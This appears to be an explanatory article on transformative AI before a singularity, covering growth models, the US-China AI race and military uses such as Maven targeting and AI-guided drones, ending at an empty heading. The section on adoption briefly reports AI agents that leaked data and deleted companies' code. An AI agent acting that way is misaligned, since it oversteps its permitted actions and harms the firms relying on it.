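# Transformative AI before a singularity: AI as a weapon and the race between nations to reach it first

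## What would it mean for AI to transform societies before a singularity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things for which people need thought, such as translating a letter or writing a computer program. Discussion of its future often centres on the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines improve so fast that humans can no longer predict or follow the change. AI could greatly change economies and armies well before then. An AI that writes software, steers drones or finds security flaws in a rival's computer networks can shift the balance of power between countries even if it cannot improve itself and does many other things badly. AI is *transformative* when its effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not a singularity occurs.

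### Where the terms come from

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, that one could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

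*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the word "singularity" its present sense of "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier for the general acceleration of technology, but Vinge insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of a singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". That is also a fair description of one way the years before a singularity might go.

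An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. A singularity, which people often confuse with an intelligence explosion, is where that loop would lead if it ran far enough. The loop could also start and then slow to a stop before reaching that point.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. Definitions of AGI differ in how much skill they require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires the proficiency of the most competent humans, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) requires only the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is probably part of why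 a few people say that AGI has already arrived while others expect to wait decades.

The term "transformative AI" avoids some of that argument because it sorts systems by their effect on the world. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) compared that effect to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, then gave a more detailed definition that an AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a revolution. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned most of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Or it could be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, so advanced that it becomes the main driver of the transition. An AI that qualifies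 in the third way can be very narrow. Karnofsky pointed out that an AI could lack many human abilities and still qualify by beating people in a few domains.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the term was used too loosely and proposed three levels. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it, whatever its knowledge and resources. Nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy in this way but left most of daily life alone, so AI with a similar effect on one domain would be "narrowly transformative". Electricity changed nearly every part of life, and AI with effects that broad would be plain "transformative AI", a lower bar than Karnofsky's. The agricultural and industrial revolutions went further and changed long-run trends in income, health and even war-making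 capacity, and AI on that scale would be "radically transformative". A military shock may need only the narrow kind, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought wider use of existing techniques, in surveillance or drone swarms, could plausibly cause one without further technical advances.

### Why transformation can come first

AI abilities improve at different rates. On a test of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 did little better than guessing in 2023. About 18 months later the best models outscored the experts, yet they still struggled with long, open-ended work that takes trial and error. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), suggests this is because deep learning, the method behind modern AI, needs a way to measure success. Progress has therefore so far favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers. It is easy to check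 whether a program runs or an intrusion succeeds, but there is no similar measure for deciding which research idea deserves the next three months.

Self-improvement also has to meet an unusually demanding condition that doesn't apply to replacing clerks or winning a battle. For an AI feedback loop to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort must at least double the AI's performance, over many doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, presumably including those designing the next copier, so it technically began a feedback loop, but the loop died out almost at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds that automated AI research would meet the condition at about even.

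AI is also advancing faster than the institutions around it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the big AI companies, observes that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code. They now write most of the code at those companies, he says, while Congress can take several years to pass a single law. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the last hundred years of invention with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Slow institutions can delay the benefits of AI for a long time, and they make it likely that some changes will arrive before there are rules for them.

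An AI model could write excellent software and break into computer systems better than any human team, but still need people to decide which AI research is worth doing. If writing and fixing code took up half of an AI laboratory's working time, and the model cut that time to nothing, a ten-month project would take five months. The remaining time would go to the researchers' own decisions and to experiments that run for days, so an even better coder would not speed up the work any further. The laboratory would benefit from doubling its speed once, but that would not amount to an intelligence explosion.

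A military intelligence service could use the same model to find unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids, banks and command networks, and it could exploit each flaw as soon as the model found it. The model would not need to be good at AI research or law. Even if it fell well short of AGI, it might still let its owner turn off a rival's electricity. This would be a narrow transformation in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense, and it might grow into a broader one as the same skill at software spreads through the economy.

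Recent events have come somewhat closer to this example. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, writes that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview upended cybersecurity around the world and proved that AI models are now tools of strategic consequence. He has an interest in making that claim. Finding flaws also helps the people who repair them as well as those who exploit them, and the advantage such a model gives depends a good deal on who else has one.

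### A short stage or the whole story

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the intermediate period to be brief, and their argument starts from growth rates. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. Going by trends up to early 2025, the computing power needed to run an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could increase the number of AI workers of a given ability 25-fold a year. This has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small share of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers do, total research effort starts growing at closer to the AI rate.

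To estimate what that does to technology, they use a standard growth model:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling $S$ less than doubles progress ($\lambda = 0.75$). Ideas also get harder to find as technology advances ($\beta = 2.4$). If effort grows at 4% a year, technology settles into growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For technology to advance ten times faster for a decade, effort would have to jump 21.5-fold immediately and then grow 40% a year, reaching roughly 620 times today's level. In their conservative scenario, with no feedback loop and no growth in training compute, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches the human total, or about ten million-fold in ten years. So they think a century of technological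 progress in a decade is likely even without an intelligence explosion.

The main question is whether more thinking can make up for the time that experiments take. Drug trials and particle accelerators do not run faster when more researchers work on them. In a footnote crediting the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less generous model, in which extra researchers take the easily shared tasks first and then have less and less to do. In this model, a ten million-fold increase in effort gives technological growth of 19.6% a year, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The tenfold speed-up requires 15%. They concede that on this model the case is no longer clear. They still think the compressed century is more likely than not, because mathematics and computer science wait less on experiments and because abundant thinking would make each experiment more useful.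 That seems a reasonable bet, but it depends heavily on an assumption about how research works that nobody has been able to test at this scale.

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* and a later guide to it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat the period before a singularity as all there will be, or at least all that anyone can usefully plan for. They compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects, but through a long causal chain. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the chain into four stages: a method such as a language model, a product such as an AI code editor, early adoption by individuals, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limits. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though its drawbacks are obvious to everyone involved.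 AI that improved its own design would not remove such limits, because they lie outside the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse less about AI's capabilities than readers tend to assume. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, so an AI that proves a famous theorem would do little to show who is right. The pace of change outside the laboratory once AI matches human researchers would distinguish the two views. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict that technological progress will speed up roughly tenfold within years, while Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a wide gap between what AI can do and what societies do with it will persist, whether or not AI improves itself.

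They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Pruet and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI had become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. That result is consistent with the prediction, but AI could not improve much further without contradicting it. Their claim that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself has held up less well. Rendall and colleagues argue that the central role of coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of self-improvement.

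The ordinary-technology view is less reassuring about AI as a weapon than about jobs, because a hacker can use AI without reorganising a workplace or waiting for a regulator. A later defence of the view, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, separates the two arguments. The claim that jobs will change slowly rests on slow diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into everyday use. The claim about misuse rests on resilience, meaning defences distributed across society, and holds only if governments pay for those defences.

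### From capability to power

Whichever view is right, a country gains from AI only if it has a capability, puts it to use, and gets power over others from that use. Any of these steps can fail.

To have the capability, a country needs access to a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, and enough compute to run it at scale. Rivals can obstruct this with export controls, which forbid the sale of AI chips abroad or require a license for it. A country that has exclusive hold of the capability can also lose that exclusivity, for instance when someone releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

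Several of the security officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed saw putting AI to use as the deciding difficulty. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the AI chips in the United States could produce in one day several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet they judged that output on this scale was not yet changing the foundations of national power. They also note that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. For example, the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation, let European navies reach peoples who had been safe from them.

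A country may use an AI capability widely and still not gain power from it. Its lead, meaning the time the next country needs to match what it can do now, may run out before it changes anything. A rival with a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked, can refuse demands from a country with much better AI. Only an extreme lead would give a country a decisive strategic advantage, which is large enough for it to get its way against all rivals and stay in that position.

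Public talk of a race tends to assume that AI capability brings power. In September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, an early public statement of the idea by a head of state. Vinge had made a related point in 1993, that each advance in automation offers such a compelling competitive advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's shorter version: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They warn that the mere possibility of dominance could set off a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to be safer make others feel less safe, so that they arm in turn. This can happen even if the belief that AI brings dominance is false.

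As of December 2026, frontier models write most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have settled famous open problems in mathematics, and they are good enough at finding software vulnerabilities to worry governments. They do a growing share of AI research, though people still direct much of it.

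## How does AI shift economic power between nations?

A country's military power depends heavily on its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces in a year. Governments fund soldiers, weapons and military research from that output, and in a long war they convert civilian factories to make arms. A country with a $20 trillion economy that spends 3% of it on defence spends $600 billion a year. A rival with an economy half that size has to spend 6% to match it, which leaves less for everything else. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 military aircraft and Japan about 28,000, and the difference came much more from the size of the two economies than from the quality of their engineers.

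A nation's power depends on what its economy can make as well as how large it is. China probably had the largest economy in the world in the 1830s, but much of its output was food its people needed, while Britain's smaller, industrialising economy could build steam-powered gunboats. Britain won the First Opium War (1839–42) easily. AI could increase a nation's power both by making its economy larger and by changing what that economy can make.

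### How much could AI add to output?

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won a Nobel prize in 2024, produced the best-known low estimate that same year. It rests on a simple formula:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

If AI makes a task 10% cheaper, and that task accounts for 1% of the economy, the economy saves 0.1%. Acemoglu estimated that AI would make tasks accounting for 4.6% of the economy 14.4% cheaper, which would raise total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment) by 0.66% over ten years.

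Each of those two numbers is the product of two inputs, according to a comparison in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Acemoglu assumed that AI could do tasks worth 20% of GDP, but that firms would find it profitable for only 23% of those, which gives the 4.6%. AI would then save 27% of the labour cost, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the value of such tasks, which gives the 14.4%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year with inputs of 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, and got 6.8%. Their result is about ten times Acemoglu's, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three, because the differences multiply.

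Both estimates predate capable AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Acemoglu has since told the Washington Post, in remarks that MIT News reproduces, that AI accelerated around the start of 2026 and that agents are "certainly much better" at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025, since updated) reports that in October 2026 he acknowledged that agents had arrived faster than he anticipated, but maintained that firms were still slow to use them in production. His 0.66% is therefore best read as a record of what seemed reasonable in early 2024.

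Most other estimates are higher. *Miracle or Myth?*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), puts the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on how much newer models help people with consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It projects the trend forward to an average boost of 175% per task, which it converts into a 20% rise in productivity over a decade. That figure looks too high. Someone who gets 175% more done costs 64% less per task, and putting 64% into Acemoglu's formula in place of his 27% gives only about 1.6%, so most of the 20% must come from something other than the better measurements.

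The most detailed recent attempt is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's research institute published in September. Its three scenarios for the United States have no probabilities attached. The table combines the paper's GDP figures with the task shares and unemployment rates that Axios reported in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

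| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI by 2030 | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Unemployment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | almost unchanged |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% higher | nearly 12% |

In the model, GDP rises more than productivity because cheap AI work also makes it worth building more equipment. In the extreme scenario, productivity is 13.4% higher by 2030, GDP is 32% higher, and the economy is growing at 15% a year. Wages fall from 60% to 45% of national income. When Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the median answers through the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. The model leaves out some of the ways AI could speed up its own development. It also leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030.

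### Do bottlenecks hold growth back?

Suppose AI makes half of all work instant, the other half cannot speed up, and every product needs both kinds in fixed proportions. Everyone whose work has become instant can move to the slow half, which then has twice as many workers. Output doubles, and better AI cannot raise it further. In general, if AI makes a share $s$ of work instant, output can rise to at most $1/(1-s)$ times its old level. Automating 90% of work allows a tenfold rise and 99% allows a hundredfold rise, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks.

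Real economies are a bit more flexible than this, because people buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when proportions are fixed. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. At that value, output could at most quadruple if half of all work became instant. At a value of one or more, there would be no ceiling. Published estimates fall on both sides of one, so nobody knows how tight this limit is.

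Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks that limit growth "weak links". Their model attributes about half of past American growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their Princeton talk. At any given task, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people have, so the economy gains each time a machine takes over a task, but the tasks that people still do slow overall growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from the paper in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, a rate that would double the economy in under six years. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to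 economic growth* (2026) considers even that too slow and predicts at least 30%.

The case for growth of 30% or more starts from the fact that an economy can buy more machines but cannot buy more people. If AI can do nearly everything that workers do, this stops being true. Output pays for more AI workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, write output in such an economy as

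$$Y = A K^{\beta}$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $K$ is all the capital, including the AI workers, and $\beta$ measures how much extra output extra capital brings. Investment also improves technology, though with diminishing returns, and the best data they found put the strength of that effect at 0.32. Growth keeps accelerating if $\beta + 0.32$ is more than 1, so $\beta$ has to be above 0.68. This is not a demanding condition. It means that, with technology held fixed, doubling all the machines and AI workers has to raise output by only about 60%.

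They also show that growth could exceed 30% a year without any new technology, if AI workers were cheap enough to build:

$$\bar{c} \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work, and $s$ is now the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Combining an estimate of the human brain's computing power with the price of hardware gives about $15,000 per AI worker. At that price, a savings rate of 20% would be enough, and Western countries have saved that much before. The least certain parts of this calculation are the brain estimate and the assumption that AI software could be as efficient as a brain.

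Erdil and Besiroglu build on a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, who argued that something similar has happened before. For most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. Growth accelerated until about 1900, when population growth stopped keeping pace with wealth. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even, and list regulation and shortages of land and energy among the things that could prevent it.

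The two camps disagree about whether AI will be able to do almost every task, including physical work, or whether some essential tasks will stay with people and hold back the rest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in a survey of experts. Their forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect an economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

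In a 2026 model by Davidson and others, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this model with Jones and Tonetti's. For the next few years, the argument that bottlenecks will prevent explosive growth seems stronger, because robots lag well behind software and much of the economy is physical, but these conditions are weak evidence about 2040.

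### What would a gap in growth add up to?

Small differences in growth take a long time to change the balance between countries, and large ones do not. If two economies start out equal and grow at rates $g_1$ and $g_2$, the ratio between them after $t$ years is

$$\left(\frac{1+g_1}{1+g_2}\right)^{t}$$

If two economies start at the same size and one grows 5% a year while the other grows 2%, the faster one is 1.34 times as large after ten years. If it grows 20% a year instead, it is about 5.1 times as large after ten years and could realistically outgrow every rival. After only two years it is already 1.38 times as large, slightly more than it would reach in ten years at 5%. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would shift the balance by a similar amount by 2030 if it happened only in the United States.

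The leading country might not have the AI to itself for long. If the slower country gets the same AI one year later and then also grows at 20%, the ratio between their economies stops at 1.18, or at 1.04 if the delay is three months. A short lead in AI models therefore brings little economic advantage unless the follower is also slower to put them to use, for example because it lacks the power stations and data centres to run them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that military advantages compound along with economic ones, but this too requires the gap in growth to last.

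### What has AI done to economies so far?

Korinek told Michigan Public that AI will have no economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it". An estimated 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, according to figures cited in an Economist article in The Nightly.

The gains from using AI may take a while to appear. Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto told a meeting of economists that companies that use AI heavily lose about 1.3% of their productivity at first and improve later (The Asia Business Daily, 2026). Economists pointed out to the Forecasting Research Institute that electrification, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use.

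National statistics are harder to interpret. In March 2026 the economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that newly revised American figures were beginning to show gains from AI. The Economist article gives reason to doubt this. Tighter immigration policy and a fall in temporary employment removed many people from less productive jobs, which raises average productivity even if no individual worker becomes more productive. Both effects could be present, and the national totals don't show how much each contributed.

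American companies are investing far more in AI than Chinese companies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025. China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion, though a Bank of America estimate put the Chinese total at $98 billion. *Two Loops* expected the four American companies to spend a little over $400 billion in 2026. By April their plans had reached $650 billion, according to Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a House committee that month. That is about 2% of American GDP. These sums show how much the companies expect from AI, but the spending will prove a mistake if customers do not eventually pay for it.

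Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on jobs in the macroeconomic data as relatively muted so far, even though its use has grown rapidly. They say this could mean either that the effects will stay small or that the economy is at the very beginning of something much more extreme.

A country can also lose economic power without taking part in the race. The Philippines, for example, has a large industry of call centres and similar firms that serve foreign companies. If AI takes over this work, income that now goes to workers in Manila would go to AI companies, most of them American.

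### Does it matter more to invent AI or to spread it?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that AI will shift power between countries according to how widely each one uses it, rather than which one invents the best AI. This challenges the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries. Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses throughout an economy and whose benefits take decades to appear. In his account, the country that gains most from such a technology is the one that trains enough ordinary engineers to put it to work everywhere.

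He supports this with evidence from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain benefited more from the spread of iron machinery, and of mechanics who could build and repair it, than from its famous cotton mills. In the second, Germany led in chemicals and in much of the science, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely. In the third, Japan took over much of the market for memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. The United States stayed ahead because its firms adopted computers more broadly and its universities trained far more people to program them.

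Three cases are not many, and each has other explanations. The United States of 1900 also had a larger population than Germany and vast natural resources, and Japan had a financial crash in the early 1990s. Still, AI has fit the pattern so far. Models improved enormously in the three years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but most American workers still did not use generative AI at work in late 2025.

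AI could be an exception for several reasons. Most importantly, it might supply the skills that a technology normally needs before it can spread. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can rewrite a company's old software, and a better one might reorganise the company's work. The country that invented such an agent would get the benefits of widespread use much sooner. It could also keep AI from other countries more easily than earlier technologies, by running the best models in its own data centres and refusing access to foreigners, although open-weight models weaken that advantage. And if AI speeds up AI development enough, the inventor's lead could grow faster than a follower can spread the AI it has.

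Using AI as a weapon, by contrast, may take only a few people. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the weak links that delay AI's economic benefits could hasten its dangers. Automating most of the links in a chain brings little gain, but breaking one can stop the whole chain. A person with an AI that is superhuman at software could do this by hacking the financial system. Ding's argument is strong for economic power but much weaker for an advantage that a single team gains from an exclusive tool.

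Ding has also accepted that inventing first may matter to some degree. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes a 2025 piece in which Ding divides the contest into a sprint to advanced AI and a marathon of adoption that begins when the sprint ends. Jackson, a researcher at RAND, adds that accidents reduce the benefits of adoption. AI agents have already leaked data and deleted companies' code. A country that adopts AI later but has fewer accidents could therefore benefit more than an earlier adopter. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical and cannot show how likely this is, but they suggest that counting adopters is a poor way to measure success.

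### The American and Chinese bets

The largest American AI companies have spent most of their money on frontier models, expecting everything else to follow from greater capability. China's government has placed more emphasis on putting AI to use. In August 2025 its State Council launched the "AI Plus" initiative, which, according to Luong, makes widespread adoption the organising principle of Chinese AI policy. The initiative covers science, industry, public services and government, and aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% penetration by 2027.

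Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI, though companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it. The policymakers want AI to make factories, hospitals and laboratories more productive, and they concentrate on making models cheap, getting people to use them and building them into physical products. The Chinese robot maker Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Many Chinese companies give their models away as open weights, which has made the models popular abroad. For example, Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chan also said that the United States would have a decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and AGI.

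Luong describes two feedback loops that could help the Chinese approach succeed. In the digital loop, free models attract developers, who improve and adapt them, which attracts more developers. Qwen already has over 100,000 derivatives. In the physical loop, factories and robots that run on AI produce data about real work, which companies use to make better AI for factories and robots. Chinese firms can list such data as an asset on their balance sheets. American export controls slow the digital loop much more than the physical one, because they restrict the advanced chips that matter most for training frontier models. If industrial data proves as valuable as Luong expects, the United States could not easily match China's supply, because it has fewer factories to collect data from. So far, the evidence for the digital loop is stronger than the evidence for the physical one.

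It is also unclear how much of this was a choice, and Luong leaves the question open. Chinese companies have fewer chips and less capital than American ones, so their government has good reason to say that the largest models are not the priority. If China took this approach mainly out of necessity, it might shift towards frontier models once it can make enough chips.

Colin Kahl, a former senior official at the US Defense Department, thinks that neither bet will win outright. In his Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he argues that the contest is splitting into several areas, including the best models, computing infrastructure, the technology that other countries adopt, and AI in physical machines. A lead in one area does not automatically carry over to the others. He expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American firms ahead in advanced AI services while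 Chinese firms gain ground in cheap, widely used models and in machines and factories. An earlier article by Kahl and Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, counted five races, two of which were adoption in the economy and adoption in national security organisations. Dan Wang, a writer on China whom the Lowy Institute quotes, concludes that the United States should build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and work out how to get companies to use AI.

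Kahl's argument holds as long as the areas stay separate. As in the dispute about growth, that depends on whether physical work remains a bottleneck. If it does, the country that is best at automating it gains the most, and China has the larger manufacturing base. If AI becomes able to design robots and run factories better than people can, the country with the best models might catch up in manufacturing too, though it would still have to build the factories. China's adoption plans could also fall short. Ding himself argued in 2023 that China is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them, and China would need enough trained engineers to meet its government's adoption targets.

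## How does AI change fighting on the battlefield?

Most attacks follow a sequence that soldiers call the kill chain. Someone finds a possible target, confirms what it is, chooses a weapon, gets approval, strikes and checks the result. AI can now do part of nearly every step, but the most constrained step limits how many attacks an army can make, just as bottlenecks limit an economy's output. For example, an army that finds 500 targets a day but has only 50 missiles can strike at most 50 of them.

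People still make most decisions to use force. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Its policy allows such weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Most military AI is less independent and helps people find, plan or steer.

### Finding targets and planning strikes

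Satellites, drones and radio receivers collect far more data than analysts can review. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to pick out vehicles and buildings in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir supplies. According to the Soufan Center (2026), Maven combines satellite images and other sensor data on one screen, where officers can use language models to ask questions about the data in ordinary English. People decide where to point the sensors, and they can check what the software finds against the original image.

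Maven can also propose targets, give their coordinates and rank them. Commanders then decide which to strike. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that a US Army cell of about 20 people using Maven had matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The Army made the comparison itself, and the Maven cell's results came from exercises, not combat.

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven by then included Claude, Anthropic's language model. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* relays a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets as officers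 planned the attack. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

The strike totals are the military's own figures. AI's contribution to them is less certain, because the accounts come from officials and unnamed sources, some of whom have reason to praise the system. The United States and its allies hit several hundred targets in a day in Iraq in 2003 without a language model. AI probably let fewer people prepare more strikes, but the totals do not show how many more.

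A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which might leave little time for checking. Officers had presumably approved many of the targets in advance, so this is not the time anyone spent on each. Still, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which favours bringing AI into military command, warns that at this kind of pace human oversight could shrink to reflexively clicking "accept, accept, accept". Speed also multiplies mistakes. If 1% of 13,000 strikes hit the wrong thing, there would be 130 mistakes.

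On the first day of the campaign, a strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an American investigation, then under way, had found the United States responsible. That finding does not show whether Maven proposed the target or whether a slower process would have caught the error.

AI can also draft whole plans, which officers call courses of action. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a trial of this at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in 2025. A general involved in Air Force experiments that year said AI produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while human planners took 16 minutes to produce three. The general added that not all of the AI's plans were workable. Commanders still had to set the aim, decide how much risk to accept and find the plans that would fail.

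### Drones that lose their radio link

In Ukraine, both sides rely heavily on small drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in February 2025 that these drones caused 60–70% of the damage to Russian military equipment. They also found that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video, failed to reach their targets.

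Jamming is a large part of the reason. After visiting Ukraine in 2024, Scharre reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most drones there depended entirely on a radio link to their pilots, so both sides tried to jam it. The link is weakest in the last few hundred metres, when the drone flies low and close to enemy jammers.

AI guidance takes over for the last stretch of the drone's flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and a small computer on the drone finds the same shape in each new video frame and steers towards it. The computer can do this without identifying what kind of vehicle it is. The pilot still chooses the target, but once the link fails, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up alongside.

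Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. For a $500 drone, that would cut the cost of a hit from about $3,300 to $670. The gain is probably smaller, because Watling and Reynolds's figures imply that 20–40% of drones got through without it, and those who make or fly the new drones have an interest in reporting good results. AI-guided drones were also rare at first, making up about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024. Both armies also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a long fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them.

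In Ukraine's most famous drone attack, on 1 June 2025, its security service launched 117 drones from trucks near Russian air bases. It said that AI took over when a drone lost its signal. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that it had hit at most 20 and destroyed about 10. That was still a remarkable result for such cheap weapons, although catching parked bombers by surprise probably mattered more than the AI.

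Coordinating many drones is at an earlier stage. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 attacks, usually with one scouting drone and two bombers. Soldiers chose the target and authorised the attack, and the drones coordinated when each would drop its bombs. This could save a lot of labour by letting one person direct several drones, but the usual group of three is far smaller than the huge swarms people imagine.

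### Do many cheap machines beat a few good ones?

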